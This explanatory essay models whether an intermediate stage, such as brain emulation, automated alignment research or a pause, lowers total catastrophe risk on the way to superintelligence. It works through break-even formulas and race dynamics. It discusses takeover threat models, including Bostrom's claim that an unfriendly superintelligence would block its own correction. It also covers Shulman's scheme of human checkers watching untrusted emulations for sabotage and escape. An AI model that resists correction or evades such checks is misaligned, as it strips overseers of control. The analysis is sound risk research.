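# When an intermediate AI stage raises or lowers total risk

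## What a staged transition is and which risks it adds together

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. Many of the researchers who expect it think it could end in an irreversible catastrophe, and some of them want to reach something weaker first, in the hope that it will make the last step safer. This path is a staged transition, and the weaker step is its intermediate stage. The question for every such plan is whether it is safer than building superintelligence directly.

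The danger is largely one of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise unnoticed. The philosopher Toby Ord, talking to Andy Fitch about Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), compared humans with chimpanzees, clever animals whose fate depends on a cleverer species. A capable enough AI could put humans in the same position. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity would probably get only one attempt at alignment, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. Catastrophe here includes extinction and, following Ord, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever escape. Total risk is the chance of any such outcome over a whole path.

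The companies closest to building superintelligence have plans for controlling it. In a podcast recorded in June (Reed, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, said that these plans are broadly similar and could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

### The main proposals

Whole brain emulation, the oldest of the current proposals, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Its supporters hope that an emulation would keep human motives. Because it would run on a computer, people could also copy it and speed it up to create a large, fast workforce for alignment research.

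A more recent plan is to have AI do that work. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team aimed to build an automated researcher of roughly human level, then use vast computing power to scale up its work.

In iterative deployment, developers release AI systems in many small steps of capability, rather than through a single intermediate stage, and use what they learn from each release to make the next one safer.

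The fourth proposal is to halt AI development and make humans smarter. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, attributes it to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They hold that humans at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment and should leave it to enhanced successors. This plan overlaps with the emulation plan, since emulation is one way to enhance a human, but it halts AI development in the meantime. Plans can also be chained. For example, Carlsmith mentions a narrow "scientist AI" that would help develop brain emulation.

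### State risk and step risk

To compare such paths one has to know how danger adds up along them, and Bostrom's book supplies the usual vocabulary. A state risk is the chance of catastrophe that builds up with each year spent in a condition. A step risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe in moving from one condition to another. (Ord's name for it is "transition risk".)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a heart patient to illustrate state risk and step risk. Untreated coronary disease is a state risk because the small daily chance of a fatal heart attack adds up over time. Bypass surgery is a step risk because the patient may die during the operation but no longer faces that danger after surviving it.

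A small yearly state risk becomes large if it lasts. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses 0.1 per cent a year as an illustrative background rate of human extinction, which adds up to about 1 per cent over a decade and 9.5 per cent over a century. Step risk depends instead on how well the person taking the step has prepared. Bostrom points out that running across a minefield at twice the speed does not halve the danger. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that state risks are therefore a reason to hurry out of the condition that causes them, while step risks create no general presumption for hurry or delay.

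Superintelligence can both add to total risk and reduce it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats its creation as a step risk. The cumulative chance of catastrophe jumps when the first superintelligence appears, then probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent all others. Delaying superintelligence therefore gives more time to prepare for the step but adds years of exposure to other risks, such as war and engineered pandemics.

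Bostrom judged a catastrophe within a decade very unlikely if technology stayed at its 2014 level, so he thought that delaying superintelligence by ten years would add little risk and might help a good deal. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10^22 stars and no sign of a civilisation around any of them, so some step between a lifeless star system and a space-faring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably something that strikes before superintelligence, because a rogue superintelligence would spread through space as visibly as its makers. The years before superintelligence would then be more dangerous than they look. One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers and never spread into space. Amodei's argument is too indirect to give a yearly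 risk. A simpler reason for caution about Bostrom's estimate is that technology has advanced since 2014.

An intermediate stage carries both a step risk, from entering it, and a state risk, from living in it. If *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) is right that catastrophe can also come gradually, AI is a state risk as well as a step risk. On the paper's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. This is worse than an ordinary state risk, such as an asteroid strike, which is about equally likely every year. Under the accumulative hypothesis, each bad year makes the next one more dangerous, apart from partial recoveries.

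The distinction between step risk and state risk is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Bostrom called superintelligence a step risk only if it arrives fast. In his 2026 paper, he allows that there may be no single moment of launch, only a series of advances and deployments. Iterative deployment deliberately divides one large step into many small ones. If those steps come close enough together, their combined risk looks a lot like a state risk.

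A staged path adds together the state risk of the years before the stage, the risk of the step into it, the state risk while it lasts, and the risk of the step from there to superintelligence. The direct route, the path people would take without the stage, has only the state risk of the years before superintelligence and the risk of a single step to it.

### The argument the proposals share

With two extra items on the bill, a stage has to earn its place. The four proposals differ a great deal in their engineering, but the case for each has the same skeleton:

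1. People can reach the stage more safely than they can reach superintelligence directly.
2. The stage yields something that makes the last step safer.
3. There is time to use it before anybody takes the last step.
4. The stage's own dangers, and its effect on the pace of AI development, do not cancel the gain.

If all four hold, the staged path has a lower total risk than the direct route.

Advocates tend to focus on the claim that the stage is safe to reach. Their case depends on it, since a stage as dangerous as superintelligence itself could hardly lower total risk, whatever people learned from it. The claim is also open to dispute. Emulations are supposed to be safe because they are human, but Carlsmith suspects that people are comfortable with human motives mainly because society limits what any one person can do. There is no historical record of humans routinely turning down a chance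 to take over when they were likely to succeed.

What the stage yields can be of three kinds: learning, time and leverage.

Societies mostly improve by trial and error, but as Ord told Fitch, nobody can learn from an error that ends everything. An intermediate stage lets people make errors they can survive. How much they learn from it probably depends on how closely it resembles what comes next. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that safety research moves at a moderate pace while researchers have only precursor systems to study, then speeds up sharply once they can run and probe the real one. It assumes this "safety windfall" lasts from weeks to about a year before returns diminish. This is a reasonable modelling assumption, not a finding, and it favours stages close to the final system. Researchers may work very well with an emulated brain, for example, but learn little from it about how an artificial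 mind goes wrong.

Time means calendar time before the last step. Bostrom gave two reasons to expect a later superintelligence to be safer: researchers would have longer to work on controlling it, and institutions might keep improving in the meantime. A halt to AI development adds time by definition, but other stages don't necessarily. A stage that helps its builders do alignment research may also help somebody else build stronger AI sooner.

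Leverage is labour together with the power to act. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, emulations running 100,000 times faster than a brain do 50,000 years of thinking about AI safety during a six-month lead over their competitors. Such labour can replace calendar time on problems that thinking can solve. Bostrom noted that calendar time may be what matters when the solution has to come from experience. Nobody can speed up the experience of living with a new technology in the same way. AI systems might also add to the power to act by helping governments negotiate, monitor and enforce a halt, though Carlsmith doubts how much this would achieve if the real obstacle is political will.

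Carlsmith also distinguishes each developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, from its safety range, the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Learning and labour widen the range, while restraint holds back the frontier. A stage helps if it widens the range faster than it pushes the frontier outwards, but every one of the proposals could in principle push the frontier out faster than it widens the range.

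That is why the fourth premise matters so much. An attempt at brain emulation might instead produce what Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, a machine that uses some of the brain's methods but lacks human motives, and he thought this kind of AI was especially unsafe. Even a real gain in safety can increase overall risk. Binder describes a government that fears nuclear war and will therefore accept a greater risk from superintelligence than would be sensible for humanity as a whole. A published safety technique might reduce the risk just enough for that government to go ahead, even though the risk would still be far higher than anyone else would accept.

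### The right comparison

Even if emulations are safer than superintelligence, that alone doesn't justify building them first, because superintelligence would still follow unless we had a way to stop at emulations. Bostrom made this point about molecular nanotechnology. Superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way around. Humanity therefore faces both sets of risks if nanotechnology comes first, but only those of superintelligence if superintelligence does. The same holds for any stage that leaves the step to superintelligence as dangerous as before.

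Suppose, for illustration, that the direct step to superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk and the step into the stage carries 5 per cent. If the stage doesn't change the risk of the last step, the staged path carries a 24 per cent risk, because the 5 per cent is added to 20 per cent of the remaining 95. The total is higher than on the direct path, even though the step into the stage is only a quarter as risky as the direct step. The break-even condition is how far the last step's risk must fall for the two paths to be equally risky. For emulations, Bostrom thought that the later AI step would probably become safer, but he found the net effect "very unclear" after adding the risk of the emulation step. He concluded that the emulation path should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about ordinary humans managing the arrival of AI.

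A staged path should be compared with the other available paths, all of which carry risk. Bostrom (2026) describes the choice as one between different risky trajectories. Some of a stage's danger may also be present on the direct route, and that part should not be counted as risk the stage adds. If AI companies are going to build systems that can do alignment research whether or not anybody plans for it, the plan adds risk only by changing how long people stay at that level, what work they give the systems, or how quickly the next step comes. Nearly all the risk of emulation, by contrast, is additional, because emulation is a detour through neuroscience.

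The comparison also depends on how soon superintelligence is expected. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, and he expected a push towards it to matter mainly if AI came late. If superintelligence is two or three years away, as Irving expects, emulation cannot come first unless someone halts AI. Carlsmith accordingly notes that such a plan might have to start with a global pause, in which case the total risk of the staged path includes the risks of the pause.

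Finally, people could stop at a stage. Carlsmith counts this as a "costly non-failure" because humanity keeps control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. Stopping removes the risk of the last step from the total, but the state risk continues. In Binder's model, if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed positive level, however low, waiting long enough ends in extinction. At 0.1 per cent a year, though, that would take a thousand years on average, much longer than the wait in any of these plans.

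## How to calculate whether a stage lowers total risk

In the example of a 5 per cent entry risk and a 20 per cent direct route, the two paths break even when the risk of the last step falls to just under 16 per cent. That ignores anything that might go wrong during the stage itself. The full calculation needs five quantities:

- d: the risk of the direct route
- a: the risk of entering the stage
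- h: the hazard during the stage, meaning the yearly rate of catastrophe from any source, including war and pandemics
- T: the length of the stage in years
- s: the risk of the last step, from the stage to superintelligence

All the numbers in the examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and informed people disagree enormously about them.

### The break-even condition

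It is easier to count survival than catastrophe. On the staged path, people have to survive the entry, then the years in the stage, then the last step. The chance of surviving the entry is 1 − a and the chance of surviving the last step is 1 − s. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of surviving T years of it is exp(−hT), so three years at 2 per cent a year leave a 94.2 per cent chance of survival. Each of these chances assumes that people have survived everything before it, so the overall chance is their product. The stage lowers total risk when

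(1 − a) · exp(−hT) · (1 − s) > 1 − d

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) graphs the same arithmetic. With the chance of survival on a logarithmic scale, a constant hazard is a downward-sloping straight line and a risky transition is a vertical drop. The direct route has one long drop. An intermediate stage replaces it with a drop, a slope and a second drop, and lowers total risk if the three together fall less than the single drop.

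Suppose the direct route carries a 30 per cent risk and the stage would halve the risk of the last step to 15 per cent. The stage lasts three years at a hazard of 2 per cent a year. If entering the stage carries a 5 per cent risk, the chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.942 × 0.85, or 76 per cent, and total risk falls from 30 per cent to about 24 per cent. If entry carries a 15 per cent risk, total risk rises to about 32 per cent. The two routes carry equal total risk when the entry risk is about 12.6 per cent.

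So a stage can raise total risk even if it halves the risk of the last step, is half as dangerous to enter as superintelligence, and lasts only three years, with fairly low risk during that time.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes each step's contribution to total risk easier to see. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how fast to develop AI, uses cumulative hazard, where a total of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). Halving the risk of the last step from 30 to 15 per cent lowers its cumulative hazard from 0.357 to 0.163, a reduction of 0.194. Three years in the stage add 0.06, so the stage lowers total risk only if entering it adds less than 0.134, which is equivalent to a 12.6 per cent risk.

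The sum extends to any number of stages, so it also covers iterative deployment. In Gan's model, step hazard depends on how much capability developers add, not on how fast they add it. If nobody learns anything between steps, dividing one large step into twenty small ones leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds the state hazard of the extra months. Any safety benefit from small steps in this model therefore has to come from what people learn between them.

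### Why pessimists can accept a riskier stage

If the hazard is fixed at 2 per cent and the stage at three years, the highest acceptable entry risk depends heavily on how dangerous the direct route looks.

| Direct route (d) | Last step after the stage (s) | Survival of last step relative to direct route | Highest acceptable entry risk (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 2.00 times | 47% |
| 30% | 15% | 1.21 times | 12.6% |
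| 5% | 3% | 1.02 times | none |

The stage in the first row cuts the risk of the last step by only five percentage points, compared with fifteen in the second row, yet it justifies almost four times the entry risk, because lowering the risk from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the chance of survival. When the direct route is very dangerous, a stage can therefore lower total risk even if entering it is also dangerous.

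The reverse is true for an optimist who puts the direct risk at 5 per cent. The stage would then raise total risk even if entering it were safe and it made the last step perfectly safe, because its three years alone carry a 5.8 per cent risk. An optimist should therefore want a very short stage or none.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a stage and still rationally disagree about whether to enter it. This arithmetic underlies Bostrom's view that brain emulation is a path for pessimists. But the case for entering a stage requires both pessimism about the direct route and some optimism that the stage would make the last step safer. Someone who puts the risk of the last step at 95 per cent with or without the stage should not accept any entry risk.

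Published estimates cover most of this range. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for slowing AI development, gives an example in which the last stretch of development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The stretch takes a year and a half and runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance falls to about 40 per cent under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. For three companies, the group calculates that this averages roughly 1 per cent per company per month. The figures are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. On these figures, slowing down raises the chance of survival from 25 to 60 per cent, so it would be worth doing even if imposing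 the regime carried a one-off risk of up to 58 per cent.

Others are much less worried. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. These figures cover different periods and events, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show how much reasonable people's values of d could differ.

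A government that believes the first row of the table might enter a stage that carries a 40 per cent risk. If that row is right, entering raises the chance of survival from 5 per cent to 5.7. If the second row is right, entering lowers it from 70 per cent to 48. A government unsure which row is right should average the two results, weighted by how likely it thinks each row is. It would have to be about 97 per cent sure of the first, pessimistic row before entering improved the overall chance of survival. The pessimist's tolerance for risk is therefore rational, but it depends on a confidence that few people could justify, and a mistake would harm others.

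### How long to stay

The examples so far fix both the length of the stage and the risk of the last step, but the usual reason for staying longer is to make the last step safer. Let s0 be the risk of the last step on the first day of the stage, and suppose that research and experience reduce it at a steady proportional rate δ, so that after T years

s = s0 · exp(−δT)

Staying a little longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is a further exposure to h, which matters only if people would otherwise have survived the last step, so it is h · (1 − s). The benefit is the fall in the risk of the last step, δ · s. While s is large the benefit is greater and waiting pays. As s shrinks there is less left to remove, and eventually the two are equal. Setting h · (1 − s) equal to δ · s gives the rule for leaving:

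leave when s = h / (h + δ)

The entry risk does not appear in the rule, because people in the stage have already taken it.

Binder derived this condition in 2021 for the choice of when to deploy a superintelligence. In that model, people can build one at any time, an aligned system removes all other dangers, and a misaligned one causes extinction. If the background extinction risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work cuts the deployment risk by 10 per cent a year, they should deploy once that risk falls to about 1 per cent. After that, each further year of waiting would add more background risk than it removed from deployment. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

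Binder's background risk is low because it describes a world without dangerous AI systems. If the stage itself is dangerous, the rule implies leaving sooner and accepting more risk in the last step. With the same 10 per cent progress but a hazard of 2 per cent a year, the point to leave is when the risk in the last step is about 17 per cent.

The rate of progress matters even more. Take a hazard of 2 per cent a year and a last step that starts at 30 per cent:

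| Rate of safety progress (δ) | Time for last-step risk to halve | Leave when s reaches | Length of stay | Total risk, apart from entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 14 years | 28.6% | 1 year | 29.95% |
| 15% a year | 4.6 years | 11.8% | 6.2 years | 22% |
| 50% a year | 1.4 years | 3.8% | 4.1 years | 11% |
| 500% a year | 7 weeks | 0.4% | 10 months | 2% |

When the rate of progress is 50 per cent, spending about four years in the stage cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 11. At 5 per cent, the best stay is about a year and barely lowers the risk, and below about 4.7 per cent there is no reason to stay. Very fast progress also shortens the best stay, because most of the work is soon done. Only moderate rates justify a long stay. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports the same pattern in Bostrom's 2026 timing model.

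On the same figures, if the last step is no safer on the first day of the stage than the direct route would have been, the highest entry risk worth accepting is 21 per cent when progress is 50 per cent, and less than 0.1 per cent when progress is 5 per cent. The argument for a stage therefore depends mostly on δ, which Gan calls the central unknown. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

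Gan works through what one guess implies, starting from the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent risk, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes a twelve-month pause at the beginning of the stretch, when AI has just automated coding. Safety research continues during the pause and removes 8.3 per cent of the remaining later hazard each month, which cuts it from 1.386 to 0.493 by the end of the year. The pause adds only 0.018, because the systems in use at that point are not yet very dangerous. The total of 0.511 is a 40 per cent risk. Gan chose the 8.3 per cent to reproduce the group's figure of 40, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work this well. It shows what anyone who believes both figures must also believe about safety research, if a one-year pause is a fair stand-in for the group's regime.

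The case also shows that the effect of a pause depends on where on the path it happens. In Gan's scenario the hazard climbs steeply with capability, and three quarters of it falls in the last three months. By the end it reaches 1.2 a month, half of it from simply having such systems in use. A month's pause there would add nearly 0.6 to cumulative hazard, while research at the usual rate could remove no more than about 0.1. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, because smarter AI systems could then help with alignment and governance. Both positions are coherent, and which is right depends on whether stronger systems speed up safety research faster than they become dangerous to keep running. Gan's result also depends on an assumed even split between state and step hazard.

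Delay may also make the last step riskier. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists war and a hardware overhang among the things that could make AI riskier after a delay. An overhang is unused computing power that allows a sudden jump in capability once a barrier is removed. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that a long international slowdown could leave large amounts of computing power idle, leading to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. If the risk of the last step grows with time, the rule for leaving no longer applies, and every extra month in the stage raises total risk.

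Finally, people may have to leave the stage sooner than they would like. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With progress at 50 per cent, leaving after one year instead of four gives a total risk of about 20 per cent, so the first year provides more than half of the possible gain. A deadline is harder to meet if the stage must also meet a fixed safety standard. Gan considers a cap on hazard of about 1.6 per cent per company per month, with no more than a year of delay. Without any safety research, the most capable system in the scenario would exceed the cap by a factor of about 57. Even if all computing power went into that research, bringing the system under the cap would take 17 months, and the plan allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's guess, no rule can satisfy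 both the cap and the limit on delay.

### When the risks are correlated

Whatever makes a stage dangerous to enter may well make the last step dangerous too, and the most obvious such factor is the difficulty of alignment. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out plans for three kinds of world: one where current techniques are nearly enough, one where alignment takes substantial work, and one where it is impossible. If nobody knows which of these worlds we are in, a and s are each averages over very different possibilities, and multiplying them gives the wrong answer.

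Total risk should be calculated separately for each level of alignment difficulty and then averaged. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and ignore the hazard during the stage. If alignment is easy, entering the stage carries a 1 per cent risk and the last step 2 per cent, for a total of about 3 per cent. If it is hard, the risks are 19 and 58 per cent, for a total of about 66 per cent. The average total risk is therefore about 34.5 per cent. Averaging the risk of each step first gives 10 per cent for entry and 30 per cent for the last step, which combine to a total of 37 per cent, which is too high.

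The total is lower because the failures overlap. A catastrophe on entering the stage tends to happen in the scenario where the last step would probably have failed anyway, so it adds less to the total risk. Advocates of a stage who combine average risks as if they were independent therefore slightly overestimate the risk of their own plan.

Surviving the entry should not reassure them much, though. People survive it 81 per cent of the time even in the hard world, so survival is weak evidence that they are in the easy one. It lowers the chance of the hard world only from 50 per cent to 45, and the expected risk of the last step only from 30 per cent to 27. A long run of uneventful deployments could mislead people in the same way, if the systems would have behaved well at that level in either world. A result that is much more likely in one world than in the other would be more useful. If an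 AI system is four times as likely to pass a test when alignment is easy, a pass would lower the chance of the hard world from 45 per cent to 17.

Ignoring uncertainty about the yearly hazard causes a related error. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an article for converting experts' estimates of about a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next year into a chance of over 50 per cent within a century. The calculation treats each year as a fresh toss of a coin with known odds, but nobody knows the odds, and each peaceful year is some evidence that they are low.

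The correction hardly matters for a short stage and is mainly relevant to stages that last decades. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 per cent a year, the risk over three years is 5.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent using the average hazard of 2 per cent. Over thirty years, the risk is about 39 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent using the average.

### What the calculation leaves out

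The formula treats humanity as a single decision-maker choosing between two paths. In practice, several companies and governments choose, and each has reasons to leave a stage before humanity as a whole would want to.

Suppose a company faces the case where the best stay is about four years, with a hazard of 2 per cent, progress of 50 per cent and a last step whose risk starts at 30 per cent. If each year of waiting also gives the company a 20 per cent chance of losing the race, and it regards losing as no better than catastrophe, it will add the 20 per cent to the hazard. Under the rule, it should then leave when the risk of the last step is below about 31 per cent. The risk is already below that at the start, so the company leaves on the first day.

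Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this race in detail. Three companies each decide how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. When they race, they go from automated coding to expert-beating AI in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit disappears. Gan fitted the model so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so it can't show that real companies behave like this. The 4 per cent figure also relies on the same guess about safety research as the twelve-month pause. If that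 research achieved much less, slowing down could increase the risk, because the companies would spend longer with dangerous systems and learn little. Where waiting does lower total risk, though, it's possible that no single company will stay in a stage that would benefit everyone collectively.

A stage can also change the risk for people who never enter it. The condition treats d as fixed and assumes that nobody takes the direct route once somebody has chosen the stage. In the first example, a 5 per cent entry risk gave a total of 24 per cent. Suppose there is also a one-in-three chance that a rival builds superintelligence directly in the meantime. The rival gets there sooner by using knowledge that spilled over from the stage, but has less time to prepare, so its step carries a 40 per cent risk instead of 30. The total for the staged path is then about 31 per cent, and the direct route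 would have been slightly safer.

A fair comparison counts how the world would change if somebody pursued the stage, including how everybody else would respond. For example, the AI Futures Project argues that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal.

Counting only the chance of catastrophe also treats all catastrophes as equally bad and all successes as equally good. *Total existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two counterexamples. A future of suffering on an astronomical scale would be far worse than extinction. And some technologies that add to the risk, including AI, also bring humanity closer to the best it could achieve, so judging them by risk alone undervalues them. Even modest differences in value can change whether a stage is worth entering. In the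 example where a stage cuts total risk from 30 per cent to 24, the stage would no longer be worth entering if it also made the resulting future 10 per cent less valuable. Delay causes this kind of loss for anyone who gives great weight to people now alive, because many of them would die waiting. This is why Bostrom (2026) often accepts high risks of catastrophe.

Finally, the formula assumes that people will take the last step, and so omits a possibility that favours stages, which is that people might stop at one for good. A fixed background risk like Binder's would eventually kill them, but Sandberg points out that they could survive indefinitely if the hazard shrinks fast enough. A hazard that starts at 2 per cent a year and falls by a fifth every year adds up to a risk of about 10 per cent over all future time, less than the 15 per cent risk of the last step in the first example.

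The option to stop lowers total risk most when people can learn during the intermediate stage which world they are in. In the example with easy and hard alignment, suppose they go on to superintelligence if they learn that alignment is easy, and stop and live with that shrinking hazard if they learn that it is hard. Total risk falls from 34.5 per cent to about 15 per cent, although entering the stage is as dangerous as before and the last step is no safer in either world. People would need a test that can distinguish the two worlds and the power to make everybody stop.

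## The case for brain emulations before artificial superintelligence

Whole brain emulation has one clear advantage over any stage made of AI systems: its builders would start with a familiar kind of mind. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, argued that this probably makes emulation a safer place from which to take the last step. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match humans at most kinds of thinking.)

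### What emulations would bring

A powerful mind rearranges the world to suit its goals, and Salamon thought that most large-scale rearrangements would kill us. A designed mind could have almost any goals, so it is very hard to design one that would leave us alive. An emulation, by contrast, copies a particular person closely enough to have that person's goals. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) adds that nobody would have to define fairness or happiness in terms a machine could use. That advantage matters less now that language models have learned from human writing what people mean by such words. But making an AI system care about fairness is still an unsolved problem, while an emulation of a fair-minded person would care about it from the start.

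Because emulations would be people, much of the safety work could be done before the technology exists. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggested using existing knowledge of psychology to choose whom to emulate, and designing institutions that would give emulations good reasons to cooperate. Because emulations would also be software, their builders could test them in ways no employer could test an ordinary person. They could start the same person many times from the same saved state, watch what they do in different situations, and copy only the people who behave well.

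Speed is another argument for developing emulations first. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. Salamon imagined a project with a similar lead in emulation and enough computing power to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a brain. In four calendar years, the emulations would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety measures for the last step, or 400 years at a hundredfold speed-up. The speed-up helps in the same way as in Bostrom's six-month scenario and has the same limit.

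The speed of emulations would also change how hardware progress affects safety. Chips improve every year and human brains don't, so it takes less and less understanding to build a dangerous AI by brute force. Emulations would speed up along with the chips, so computers would not get faster relative to them. They would have far more thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would favour careful theory over brute force. They could also keep a closer watch on any AI they were testing.

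Salamon and Shulman didn't think the world could stay at the emulation stage. If human researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so emulation ends either in AGI or in some permanent halt to research. They thought present conditions were also unstable and would eventually lead to extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion, whether controlled or uncontrolled. The case for emulation therefore depends on whether it makes a controlled intelligence explosion more likely. Salamon thought it probably did, and said that most people at a 2009 workshop on the subject agreed, though this was an informal poll of enthusiasts.

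### Why face a second transition

If AI follows emulation anyway, humanity has to survive two transitions instead of one. Eth accepts this but argues that the first would be mild. The brain tolerates small disturbances, so a slightly faulty emulation might still be a recognisable and decent person, whereas a small mistake in an AI's goals could be fatal. A bad emulation would also find it hard to take over, since none of the billions of human-level minds already in the world has done so. It couldn't easily redesign itself into something much smarter either, because the brain is so complicated, so people would probably have time to stop it.

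On this view, nearly all the risk lies in the second transition, and emulations could make it safer. Eth expects the public to insist on uploading people who are unusually able and ethical, at least at first. Their emulations could think faster than anyone alive, and could give an AI in training far more feedback on human values than ordinary humans have time for. Eth argues that if a team like that couldn't build a safe superintelligence, ordinary humans would be even less likely to.

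This is a good argument about the emulations' ability, but they would also be working under different conditions. Eth draws on *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson predicts what an economy of emulations would look like. Employers copy whoever is most profitable, and the typical emulation ends up smarter, more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than the typical human. By then, the market rather than the public would determine who gets copied. But the economy is also much more competitive than ours, and firms racing to build AI might treat safeguards as optional. A brilliant team under that pressure could well do worse than an ordinary team with plenty of time.

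### If the first emulations are bad copies

The case so far assumes faithful copies. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) points out that useful emulations may arrive before faithful ones. The first might be less like digital copies of carefully chosen people than like brain-damaged amnesiacs, gradually altered by engineers until they work well. A company or government that waited for faithful emulations could lose an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't, and the longer the wait, the more likely somebody would be to use the unfaithful ones widely.

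Shulman's answer is to shorten the wait by having the bad copies do the research needed to make good ones, while humans check their work for sabotage and attempts to escape. The checking limits the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that emulations run a hundred times faster than people and that every hundred hours of their work needs five hours of human checking. The work takes one hour and the checking five, so research goes about 17 times faster instead of 100. Even infinitely fast emulations could speed it up at most 20 times. Shulman still expected large speed-ups, and a seventeenfold gain would turn ten years of research into seven months. But the project would then depend on humans being able to spot sabotage by minds that think much faster than they do, a problem that emulation was meant to avoid.

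### Bostrom's doubts

Bostrom examined three supposed advantages of emulations over AI and had doubts about all of them, as *Superintelligence 27* summarises.

Supporters say we would understand how emulations perform because we understand people. Bostrom replied that this holds only until somebody modifies them, and that engineers can design an AI to be understandable, whereas the brain did not evolve to be understandable. His second point now looks optimistic because developers train neural networks instead of designing them piece by piece. His first point still stands, and an unmodified emulation would not stay competitive for long.

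An emulation might need to be a more exact copy to inherit human values than to do useful work. Shulman's amnesiac emulations, for example, could earn money for their owners long before anyone had copied the consciences of the original people. Bostrom also doubted that human nature was a good template, given how badly people often behave.

The last supposed advantage is a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human-level ability to something far beyond it. Emulations might need so much computing power that little would be left for a sudden expansion, or they might be faster and more numerous than humans but no cleverer. Bostrom wasn't convinced that either would slow the takeoff. He also thought that a slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but would make it more likely that many competing powers would emerge from the transition, with nobody able to enforce safety on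 the rest.

Bostrom did find reasons to expect a milder second transition. A new AI would be less of a shock to a world that already had vast numbers of fast minds. The controllers would be closer to the AI in ability, which probably makes control easier, and emulations smarter than humans would help as any cognitive enhancement would. Emulation might also extend the leading project's lead, so that it could develop AI with little interference. Bostrom thought that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but he remained unsure about its effect on total risk.

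Pessimism about ordinary humans is one reason to promote emulation. Bostrom thought that the case was also stronger for people who:

- worry less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, and a world of many competing powers
- expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time
- want superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late

The timing is the easiest of these to check. In 2026 emulation and AI do not look close at all.

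### The order of advances

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger probably depends on which of the necessary technologies matures first.

They thought it safer for emulation to arrive early, while computers are slow, because its effects would be more gradual. If the software arrives last, after decades of faster chips, its owners could run huge numbers of copies at high speed almost immediately. This conflicts with the argument about 4,000 years of thinking, since a thousandfold speed-up needs the same abundant hardware that would make the arrival sudden. So emulation probably can't provide both a gentle transition and an enormous amount of extra thinking time.

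With less confidence, they suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready once neuroscientists did, so the first population of emulations would be larger and presumably more varied. That variety would make it harder for copies of a single person to dominate. Salamon feared that one "clan" of identical copies could take over through economic competition or hacking.

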